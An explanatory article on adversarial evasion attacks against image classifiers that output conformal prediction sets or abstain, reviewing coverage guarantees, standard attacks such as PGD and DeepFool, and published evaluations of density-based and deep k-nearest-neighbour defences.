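# Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers That Return Several Labels or Abstain

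## What do prediction sets and abstention promise, and what does an evasion attack change?

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Most classifiers return exactly one label for every input, even for an input unlike anything in their training data. Two common ways to indicate uncertainty are prediction sets and abstention. A prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible for an input, and may hold one label, several or none. A classifier that can abstain gives no label when its confidence is low. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed, is the best-known way to build prediction sets. A theorem guarantees that these sets contain the true label at a rate the user picks in advance, say 90%, for any classifier and any distribution of data, provided the test inputs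 come from the same source as the examples used to set the cut-off for including a label.

An evasion attack deliberately violates that proviso. The attacker changes a test input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a trained classifier fail. The 90% figure may then no longer hold. But a classifier that can return several labels, or none, might still be harder to fool than one that must always pick a single label.

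### Split conformal prediction

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that for classification comes to this:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the labelled data. For an input x it outputs an estimated probability p(y | x) for each label y.
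2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits input x badly. The simplest choice is 1 − p(y | x).
3. Take n labelled examples kept out of training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each one with its true label.
4. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and 1 − α is the nominal level, the coverage the user asks for.
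5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and put into the set each label whose score is at or below q.

With 500 calibration examples and a nominal level of 90%, (n+1)(1−α) is 450.9, which rounds up to 451, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. With only 8 examples, the same formula gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The convention in that case is to set the threshold q to infinity and return every label, which is uninformative but guarantees that the true label is included.

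The guarantee needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the n calibration examples and the test example stays the same under any reordering. Informally, you couldn't tell from the examples themselves which one came last. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent.

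To prove this, let S be the score of the test example with its true label. By step 5, the set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q. The score function came from separate training data, so S and the n calibration scores are exchangeable too. If no two of these scores are equal, S is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks in the combined list. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, S ≤ q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below S, which means that S has rank at most k. The probability of this is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n+1)(1−α).

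Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(n+1). In the example with 500 calibration points, expected coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%. Without the "+1" in the rank calculation, the threshold would be the 450th calibration score, the plain 90th percentile, and expected coverage would be 450/501, or 89.8%, which is below the 90% target.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes in a review of the method that, once the predictor is fixed, coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores and not on whether the model is correct. A bad model therefore makes the sets larger but doesn't reduce coverage. In the extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates consider, the scores are random noise, and the sets are random collections of labels just large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time.

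### What the average hides

The 90% is an average, and it averages over two things.

The coverage guarantee averages over test inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage, so they satisfy a 90% guarantee. It would be better to have 90% coverage for each individual input, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution.

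Coverage also varies with the draw of the calibration set. For a fixed calibration set, long-run coverage is a single number near 1 − α. Over repeated draws, that number follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 1,000 calibration examples and nominal coverage of 90%, it typically falls between 88% and 92%. A one-point drop in a single experiment is therefore weak evidence of anything, whether or not there was an attack.

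The theorem's guarantee is an average over inputs, so it permits regions of the input space where the sets never contain the true label, as long as natural inputs rarely fall there. This matters more once there is an adversary, who can choose inputs in those regions.

### Two scores

Any score gives valid coverage on exchangeable data, and most of the experimental literature on attacks uses one of two.

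The score in step 2, 1 − p(y | x), is the high-probability score, or HPS. Angelopoulos and colleagues write it as −p(y | x), which ranks labels in the same order and so produces the same sets. Other papers call it THR or LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier". *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) uses LAC. A label enters an HPS set when its own probability is at least 1 − q, regardless of the other labels' probabilities.

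Romano, Sesia and Candes (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, introduced the alternative that the field now calls adaptive prediction sets, or APS. The idea is that if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, one would add labels from the most likely downwards until their total passed 1 − α. The score records how far down that running total the label sits:

s(x, y) = (total probability of all labels ranked above y) + u · p(y | x)

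Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each example, which breaks ties so that coverage exactly matches the target level. Some implementations set u to 1 instead. For an image with probabilities 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the HPS scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, and the APS scores with u = 1 are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that HPS gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely. According to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), APS spreads coverage more evenly but usually produces larger sets.

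### Abstaining by a confidence threshold

The simplest abstaining classifier returns its most likely label only if that label's probability is at least some cut-off λ. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to pick λ so that at least a share 1 − α of the answers are correct. For each candidate λ, they compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate, using the calibration examples whose top probability is at least λ. They then choose the lowest λ for which the bound is at most α at that cut-off and every higher one, since accuracy need not rise steadily with confidence. The guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, again assuming that calibration and test examples come from the same distribution.

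This guarantee concerns accuracy on only the inputs the classifier answers, whereas coverage is measured over all inputs. A classifier can therefore meet its target by answering 2% of inputs and getting nearly all of those right, so accuracy has to be reported with the answer rate, the share of inputs that receive a label. Papers on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, call the answer rate "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019) also distinguish prediction sets from classification with a reject option, which, in the older statistical form they cite, lets a classifier abstain but doesn't aim at a confidence guarantee.

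### What an attacker may do

An evasion attack replaces a test input x with x + δ, where the size of the perturbation δ, measured by a chosen norm, must stay within a budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may spread it across many values or concentrate it in one. A budget in one norm has no simple equivalent in the other. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by about 0.03, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out that perturbation but allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

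A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Attacks on cautious classifiers also differ in whether the attacker knows the score, the threshold or the rule for abstaining. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive.

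Only one step of the coverage proof fails under attack, but the guarantee depends on it. The set still contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q, but S is no longer equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks, because the calibration scores come from unperturbed examples while the attacker has chosen δ to push S upwards. If the attacker can push S above q on every input, coverage is zero, and the theorem gives no bound on the loss. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes the assumption of identically distributed data as "grossly violated" in this setting, and *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) notes that coverage is also lost in practice.

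### The stock attacks

Five attacks recur in the experiments. Researchers designed all of them to change a classifier's top label, before prediction sets received much attention.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and takes one step of size ε in the direction of its sign. It is cheap and fairly weak.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point.
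- DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one near the current input, moves just across the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the top label changes. It looks for a small perturbation instead of spending a fixed budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search as an optimisation problem, minimising the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once a wrong label leads the true one by a chosen margin.
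- AutoAttack runs a fixed collection of attacks that need no hand-tuning, some using gradients and one using only queries, and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

These attacks don't threaten prediction sets equally. PGD in its usual untargeted form raises the cross-entropy loss, which for the true label y is −log p(y | x). The HPS score of the true label is 1 − p(y | x), which rises exactly when that loss rises, so an attacker running PGD pushes S towards the threshold even without knowing about conformal prediction. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the true label and a wrong one have almost equal probability, and an HPS set may well contain both. In that case, the attack changes the predicted label without reducing coverage.

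Researchers rarely write these attacks from scratch. Foolbox is a Python library of attacks that runs against models from several deep-learning frameworks and can try a range of budgets in one call. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, supplies evasion attacks through a common interface, and its documentation for *art.attacks.evasion* lists settings for the norm, the budget and the choice between targeted and untargeted runs. By default, ART's version of AutoAttack runs ordinary PGD, two variants of PGD that adapt their own step size, DeepFool and the query-based Square attack. The original AutoAttack uses an attack called FAB instead of ordinary PGD and DeepFool, so two papers that both report "AutoAttack" may have run different sets of attacks.

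Both toolkits usually count an attack as successful if it changes the top label. Anyone testing a set-valued classifier has to build prediction sets from the perturbed inputs and use a different measure of success.

### Four outcomes, and what to count

In this example, an HPS classifier has threshold 0.60, so its set contains every label with probability 0.40 or more. The table gives the probabilities for a clean photograph of a cat and three perturbed versions, along with the output of a classifier that abstains when its top probability is below 0.50.

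| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction set | Contains "cat"? | Abstaining classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | {cat} | yes | cat |
| Perturbed, first version | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | {dog} | no | dog |
| Perturbed, second version | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | {cat, dog} | yes | abstains |
| Perturbed, third version | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | empty | no | abstains |

{dog} and the empty set both count as coverage failures, but they differ for anyone acting on the output. {dog} looks just as trustworthy as the {cat} returned for the clean input, while an empty set at least gives the user a reason to look again.

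Mean set size is a worse measure of the attack's effect. The three attacked sets hold one, two and zero labels, so their mean size is one, the same as for the clean image, although coverage across the three has dropped to a third. An attack that emptied every set would reduce the mean size to zero, which is the best possible result under the usual convention that smaller is better. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, defends that convention and adds that coverage need not be an evaluation metric, since any departure from 1 − α can only come from chance or a programming error. That is right for exchangeable data, because the theorem keeps coverage at 90%, which leaves little room for empty sets when α is small, and size then separates good scores from bad ones. Under attack, the theorem no longer guarantees coverage, and a small mean size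 may simply mean that the sets omit the true labels.

The empty-set rate also needs its own column, because empty sets are scarce on clean data at a strict nominal level, and a jump in their number is a sign that something is wrong with the inputs. How reliable this sign is depends on the score. Hechtlinger and colleagues read an empty set as "I don't know", but they object to scores built on p(y | x), because these are most likely to give an empty set when all labels are about equally probable. They think the set should hold every label for such inputs, which include the third perturbed cat. With APS and its random u, the top label has score u · p(y | x), which can exceed the threshold only if the top probability does. Empty sets therefore occur on inputs where the classifier is very confident, so it makes little sense to read them as "I don't know".

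The remaining measure is the rate of single wrong labels, such as {dog}. These errors are the closest to an ordinary successful attack, but their rate can't be calculated from the other measures. Every coverage failure is either an empty set, a single wrong label, or a set of several labels that are all wrong (probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 would give {dog, fox}). If an attack brings coverage down to 60% on 1,000 inputs, the 400 failures could all be empty sets or all be single wrong labels.

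Some implementations never return an empty set, which makes these outcomes harder to tell apart. For example, the version of APS in Angelopoulos and Bates always keeps at least the most likely label. For the third perturbed cat, it returns {cat} because cat leads by 0.02, so a coverage failure becomes a success. If the attacker had moved dog to 0.35 and cat to 0.33, it would have returned {dog}. The reported rate of single wrong labels can therefore rise or fall because of a line of code unrelated to the attack.

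## Why were cautious classifiers expected to resist attack, and did the first tests show it?

In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger and colleagues proposed scoring a label y by p(x | y), which measures how common inputs like x are among examples of class y. Most classifiers use p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. With this density score, they thought, an attacked input would probably produce either an empty set of labels or a set that still contains the true label, and both are better than a confident wrong answer.

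### Why score by density?

If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(y | x) as the density p(x | y) divided by the sum of all the classes' densities at x. This division discards the absolute size of the densities. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and typical photographs have densities near 1. An input with density 10⁻⁹ under "cat" and 10⁻¹² under "dog" looks like neither animal, yet p(cat | x) is 0.999, so a set built from p(y | x) would be {cat}, while one built from the densities would be empty. Hechtlinger and colleagues call it "hubristic bias" when ordinary classifiers give definite labels over the whole input space even though the data occupy only a small part of it.

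Their construction for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, works as follows:

1. Take a trained image network (they used one called Xception), remove its last layer, and run the training images through it. Each image becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, its features.
2. For each class y, fit a kernel density estimator to the features of that class's training images. The estimator places a small bump at every training point and averages the bumps, so its value is high wherever many images of the class lie close together.
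3. Compute this density for held-out images of class y, and choose a cut-off that a share 1 − α of them reach.
4. For a new image, put into the set every label whose density at that image reaches its own cut-off.

This is conformal prediction with −p(x | y) as the score and a separate threshold for each class, so coverage holds within every class and not only on average across classes. The method loses some accuracy because each class's density does not depend on the other classes. Picking the label with the highest density gave 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79% for the Xception network itself.

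As its designers hoped, the method returned empty sets for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. It did so for all 100 images of random noise at a nominal level of 99%, where cut-offs are very permissive, and for eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock at a nominal level of 50%. Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier, gave a single label a probability above 0.5 for seven of the eleven paintings, with labels such as "Coil" and "Spider Web".

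Unlike random noise, though, an attack is designed to cause an error. The densities also describe features that a neural network computes from the pixels, and a change too small to see in the image can move those features a long way. If they land in a region with no training data, the set will be empty, as predicted. But they could also land among the training images of a wrong class, and then the set would contain the wrong label, which would appear well supported. The coverage theorem can't be used to predict which will happen, because it holds only when nobody is choosing the inputs.

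### The Foolbox test

Hechtlinger and colleagues used Foolbox to attack the first 200 ImageNet images that a ResNet50, a standard image network, classified correctly. DeepFool and FGSM were untargeted, while PGD and L-BFGS-B each targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. L-BFGS-B, an older attack, uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for a small perturbation that produces the chosen label. The table gives coverage and the share of prediction sets that contained the attacker's label.

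| Attack | Coverage, nominal 50% | Coverage, nominal 75% | Attacker's label in set, nominal 50% | Attacker's label in set, nominal 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, untargeted | 51.0% | 77.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 49.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 72.0% |
| PGD, targeted | 10.5% | 43.0% | 9.5% | 25.5% |
| L-BFGS-B, targeted | 0.0% | 8.0% | 1.5% | 13.5% |

In the table, coverage stayed at the nominal level under the untargeted attacks but fell far below it under the targeted ones. A nominal 75% fell to 43% and 8%, and a nominal 50% fell to 10.5% and zero.

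Hechtlinger and colleagues put more emphasis on refusal. They report that under targeted attack the method mostly returned the empty set, so the attack removed the correct label without adding a wrong one. The low figures for the attacker's label are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the table doesn't show how often the set was empty. A set that contains neither the true label nor the attacker's may still contain some of the other 998.

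The published figures limit how many of the sets could have been empty. Under PGD at the 75% level, 43% of sets held the true label, so at most 57% were empty. For the sets to have been "mostly" empty in that case, about seven in eight of those that missed the true label would have to have been empty. At the 50% level, up to 89.5% of sets could have been empty under PGD and up to 98.5% under L-BFGS-B. Under L-BFGS-B at 75%, however, the attacker's label appeared more often than the true one, so at least 5.5% of the sets (11 images) held the attacker's label without the true label.

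At 50% coverage on clean ImageNet images, the method returned an empty set for 25.2% of the images and a set containing only wrong labels for another 24.8%. So even before the attacks, which also used ImageNet, only about half the coverage failures were empty sets, the safe kind of failure. In a separate experiment on classifying celebrity faces by gender, almost every failure was an empty set, but the ImageNet results show that the method doesn't fail safely in general.

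The good results for DeepFool and FGSM also deserve some suspicion. With 200 images, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way for a measured rate near 75% and about seven for one near 50%, which is enough to hide a modest loss of coverage. More importantly, the ResNet50 had classified all 200 images correctly, so they were easier than average. Their coverage without an attack was probably above the nominal level, but the table doesn't report it. If it was 85% at the 75% level, DeepFool lowered it by eight points, and comparing the result with 75% hides that drop.

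The nominal coverage levels are also low, since most users would want 90% or more. Raising coverage means lowering the cut-offs, which can add labels to a set but never remove them, so the attacker's label would appear at least as often at 90% as at 75%. Moving from 50% to 75% raised its rate from 37.5% to 72% under FGSM and from 9.5% to 25.5% under PGD. Part of the apparent resistance at 50% comes from requiring so little coverage that the sets contain few labels of any kind.

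### Attacks that never aimed at the density

It's also unclear which network the attacks tested. Hechtlinger and colleagues say they built the ImageNet densities on Xception features, but they name ResNet50 as the model for the attacks. They may have fitted new densities to ResNet50 features for this test. Or they may have computed perturbations against ResNet50 and scored the images with the Xception densities, which would make every row of the table a transfer attack. A DeepFool perturbation that only just crosses ResNet50's decision boundary might barely change the features of a different network, so nominal coverage would be unsurprising in that case. Their description fits either reading and gives no perturbation budget.

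On both readings, the attackers ignored the density score. All four attacks try to change the output of an ordinary classification layer, which the prediction sets don't use. DeepFool is the clearest case because it stops just past the decision boundary, leaving the attacked image in a border region where the true class is likely to have plenty of training examples. Finding the true label in the set there largely reflects DeepFool's stopping rule and is weak evidence of robustness. Hechtlinger and colleagues note that the untargeted attacks perturb the image as little as they can. Coverage collapsed under the attacks that made larger changes.

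A fair test would give the attacker the actual objective. The cut-offs are fixed numbers, and both the feature network and the kernel density estimator are differentiable. An attacker who knows the method can therefore search, within the budget, for a perturbation δ that makes

log p(x + δ | t) − log p(x + δ | y)

as large as possible, where y is the true label and t a wrong one. The attack fully succeeds once the density for t is above its cut-off and the density for y is below its own. *Cautious Deep Learning* has no attack of this kind.

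### What had already happened to density detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined what such an attacker could do against ten proposed methods for detecting attacked images. One of these methods, from Feinman and colleagues, was very close to the density score. It fitted a kernel density estimator to the outputs of a network's final hidden layer. When the network assigned an image to class t, the detector computed the image's density among the training images of class t and flagged the image if the density was below a threshold.

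Carlini and Wagner first ran their own attack without adjusting it for the detector. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, 80% of the attacked images had features with a higher density under the detector than the originals did. The argument for density scores assumes that attacks lower this density. Because the attack usually raised it, no threshold could make the detector work.

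On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the detector did catch the unadjusted attack. So Carlini and Wagner added the density to the attacker's objective. They minimised

‖x − x′‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0))

where x′ is the attacked image, ℓ is a penalty that disappears once the network outputs the chosen wrong label, KDE is the detector's density, c sets the balance between the terms, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training set. The last term reaches zero only when the attacked image looks more typical of its wrong class than half the training images look of theirs. In practice they worked in two phases, first finding an image that fooled the classifier and then adjusting it until the detector accepted it.

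The attack worked, but the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people begin to notice something odd about the digits. A weaker attacker, who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did just as well with perturbations of the same size.

At a nominal level of 50%, the cut-off for including a class in the prediction set is roughly the median density of that class's own examples. An image that satisfies Carlini and Wagner's condition would therefore have the attacker's label in its set even at this strict level. Their experiment shows that attacked images need not have empty sets, but it doesn't show that the true label would drop out, because the detector uses only the density of the predicted class.

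Carlini and Wagner's wider results show why security researchers now insist on adaptive attacks. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their inventors believed against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. When the attacker knew the detector and its parameters, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version of it that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

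An attack can also fail even when the attacker knows about the defence. One of the ten detectors measured how much a network's output varied when random parts of the network were switched off. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed because their combined objective gave gradient descent very uneven values to work with, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They had to construct a different objective to evade it. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust defence. A failed adaptive attack is therefore evidence of robustness only to the extent that someone has tried hard to make it succeed.

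### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, made a similar bet with a different score. Their method, DkNN for short, checks whether a network's prediction has support in the training data at every stage of the computation. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, and each layer outputs its own representation of the input. DkNN works from these representations:

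1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose representations are closest to the test input's, and record their labels.
2. For each possible label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the score of j.
3. Compute the share of calibration examples whose score, with their true label, is at least as large. This share is the p-value of j.
4. Predict the label with the largest p-value, and report that p-value as the prediction's credibility.

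A conformal prediction set at level 1 − α contains the labels whose p-values exceed α, apart from a small finite-sample correction. The set is empty when the credibility, which is the largest p-value of any label, is α or less. Flagging inputs with credibility below 0.1 is therefore almost the same as flagging inputs whose set would be empty at a nominal level of 90%.

Papernot and McDaniel tried FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated small gradient-sign steps much as PGD does. They used MNIST and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table compares the plain network's accuracy on attacked images with the same network's accuracy under DkNN.

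| Dataset | Attack | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack is normally the strongest of the three, but here it looks the weakest by far. The likely explanation is the same as for DeepFool. Papernot and McDaniel ran the attack with a required margin of zero, so it stopped as soon as a wrong label was barely ahead. Most of the neighbours in the early layers still belonged to the true class, and DkNN could recover the right answer from them. BIM kept altering the images after the label changed, and DkNN got most of them wrong. However, DkNN assigned low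 credibility to most of its errors, whereas the plain network often gave wrong labels a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM.

Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on their own method, DkNN. For each test image they picked a guide, the image from another class with the nearest first-layer representation, and perturbed the test image until its first-layer representation resembled the guide's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. They argued that these successes were not really failures of the defence, because the altered images had become ambiguous to people or depicted a different digit, and that an attacker could therefore beat DkNN only by changing what the image showed.

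Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a better attack. They pointed out that imitating one guide image at the first layer is unnecessarily hard, since the attacker only needs a large share of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. Success at the first layer also may not lead to success at later ones. The neighbour count is hard to attack directly because it has no useful gradient. A training example either is among the 75 nearest or isn't, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the count.

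They replaced this yes-or-no rule with a sigmoid function, whose value changes gradually as the distance between the test image and a training image crosses a fixed radius. Each layer's radius was the average distance from a training example to its 75th-nearest neighbour. They then picked 75 training images of a nearby wrong class and used gradient descent to bring the test image inside the radius of as many as possible, at all layers together.

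The tests used MNIST, where earlier work suggests that attacks are harder than on other tasks. DkNN had 98.83% accuracy on clean digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the guide-image attack reduced accuracy to 88.91%, while the new attack reduced it to 17.44%. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy reached zero. How robust DkNN appeared therefore depended heavily on the attack used to test it.

The new results also weaken the argument about meaning. Sitawarin and Wagner agree that some of their ℓ2 perturbations visibly changed the digits, for instance by erasing part of the stroke that separates a six from a five. But the 17.44% comes from their ℓ∞ perturbations, which usually spread across the whole image without noticeably changing what it showed.

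Credibility held up better than accuracy. With a threshold of 0.1, DkNN would reject 72% of the attacked images at the 0.2 budget and 57% at 0.3. Most attacked digits would therefore get an empty prediction set at a nominal level of 90%, which is a partial success for the original idea. But Sitawarin and Wagner had tried only to change the label, not to raise credibility. When they allowed larger ℓ2 perturbations, averaging about 3.4 in length, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the mean credibility of the successful attacks rose to 0.38, far above the threshold.

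The threshold also lowers accuracy on clean digits by 7.7 points, to 91.15%. That is very low for MNIST, as Sitawarin and Wagner note, but better engineering wouldn't remove the loss. The conformal guarantee implies that the true label's p-value will be 0.1 or below for about a tenth of clean inputs, however good the network is. A defender who rejects everything below 0.1 should therefore expect to lose nearly a tenth of correct answers. A lower threshold would reduce this loss but let more attacks through.

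### How much depends on the attack code

Two researchers using the same attack may get different results because libraries implement it differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the target network per image. It recorded the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image, and treated these perturbations together as the best achievable attack.

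Their measure, optimality, shows how close an implementation comes to that best attack across all budgets. It uses the area under the curve of the network's accuracy against the perturbation budget, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. Suppose the area is 0.9 for an attack that does nothing, 0.3 for the best achievable attack, and 0.5 for the tested attack. The tested attack has removed 0.4 of a possible 0.6, so its optimality is 67%.

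On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's DeepFool scored 40.6% under the ℓ2 norm and 46.8% under ℓ∞, and FGSM scored 62.9%. All three results were among the five worst for their norm. Foolbox's BIM scored 94.6% under ℓ∞. These scores come from a later version of Foolbox than the one Hechtlinger and colleagues used, and from different networks, so we can't use them to correct the earlier table. But they do show that DeepFool and FGSM, the two attacks under which density-based sets kept their nominal coverage, are poor attacks even against the ordinary single-label classifiers they were designed to fool.

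The same attack can also perform very differently between libraries. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had an optimality of 90.9% under the ℓ1 norm in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting, which made the toolbox restart the attack from five random points instead of one and use up its allowance of passes before trying smaller budgets. But the original code did worse on ImageNet under ℓ∞, where it scored 39.1%, against 97% for a reimplementation with a different default loss function. Cinà and colleagues advise people to audit an implementation before using it to judge a model's robustness.

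A well-audited attack can still be the wrong one for testing prediction sets. Optimality measures how close an attack comes to finding the smallest perturbation that changes the top label. An attack that does this perfectly stops at the decision boundary, where the true label is most likely to remain in the set. The nearly complete recovery of MNIST digits from the Carlini-Wagner attack is an example. Even with much better software, an evaluator who ran the benchmark's highest-ranked minimum-perturbation attack unchanged could repeat the mistake of the DeepFool test.

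## How far does coverage fall when calibration data are clean and test inputs are attacked?

An attack that stops at the decision boundary may leave the true label in the prediction set, but an attacker who wants to reduce coverage can keep perturbing the input until the true label's score exceeds the threshold q.

### Counting the inputs that cross the threshold

Let F_clean(t) be the share of inputs whose true label has a score of at most t before the attack, and F_adv(t) the same share afterwards. Calibration on clean data makes F_clean(q) roughly 1 − α. Coverage under attack is F_adv(q), so the loss is F_clean(q) − F_adv(q). *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which covers attacks on network traffic classifiers, points out that coverage can fall to zero. As the true label's probability approaches zero, its HPS score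 approaches the maximum of 1, and F_adv(q) goes to zero.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, prove that the loss also equals the share of inputs pushed out of coverage minus the share pulled in. The proof is just counting. Inputs that have coverage both before and after the attack appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves only the inputs that cross the threshold. Here are ten images with a threshold of 0.60:

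| True label's score | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Attacked | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

Coverage drops from nine images to four. The attack causes six images (B, D, E, G, H and I) to lose coverage and one (J) to gain it.

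Real attacks sometimes cause a prediction set to include a true label it had missed, though a perfect attack never would, because the budget always allows it to leave the image unchanged. FGSM takes a single full-size step and can overshoot. A targeted attack may raise the score of its chosen label at the expense of other wrong labels, while the true label's score rises slightly.

When the attack budget is small, the loss of coverage depends mostly on how many inputs have true-label probabilities just above the threshold. An HPS set contains the true label if its probability p is at least 1 − q. To first order, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can lower p by up to ε times the length of p's gradient, so only inputs with p within that distance of the threshold can lose their true label from the set. If the gradient has length 4 and the budget is 0.03, p can fall by 0.12. If true-label probabilities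 near the threshold also have a density of 0.2, about 2.4% of inputs lose coverage. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) proves a bound of this form for small budgets. With clean calibration, the bound's main term is twice the product of budget, gradient length and density.

### Why ordinary PGD is enough against HPS

The HPS score, 1 − p, rises exactly when the cross-entropy loss, −log p, does, so PGD increases both.

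Each step is also the one that an attacker working directly on the HPS score would take. Qian and Xing use the chain rule to show that the gradient of L is −1/p times the gradient of p. The factor −1/p changes the gradient's length, but FGSM and PGD in their usual forms discard the length and keep only the direction or the signs. The attacker doesn't need to know q, because a higher score can never help the true label get into the set.

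PGD can miss the highest score within the budget because a network's loss has many local peaks. Measured coverage under PGD is therefore an upper limit on coverage under the best possible attack.

The equivalence fails for APS, whose score depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. Suppose u = 1, the true label has probability 0.40, and a single rival has 0.60. The APS score is 1.00. If an attack changes the true label's probability to 0.35 and leaves two rivals with 0.33 and 0.32, the cross-entropy loss rises, but the true label now ranks first and its APS score falls to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.90, the attack would add the true label to the prediction set.

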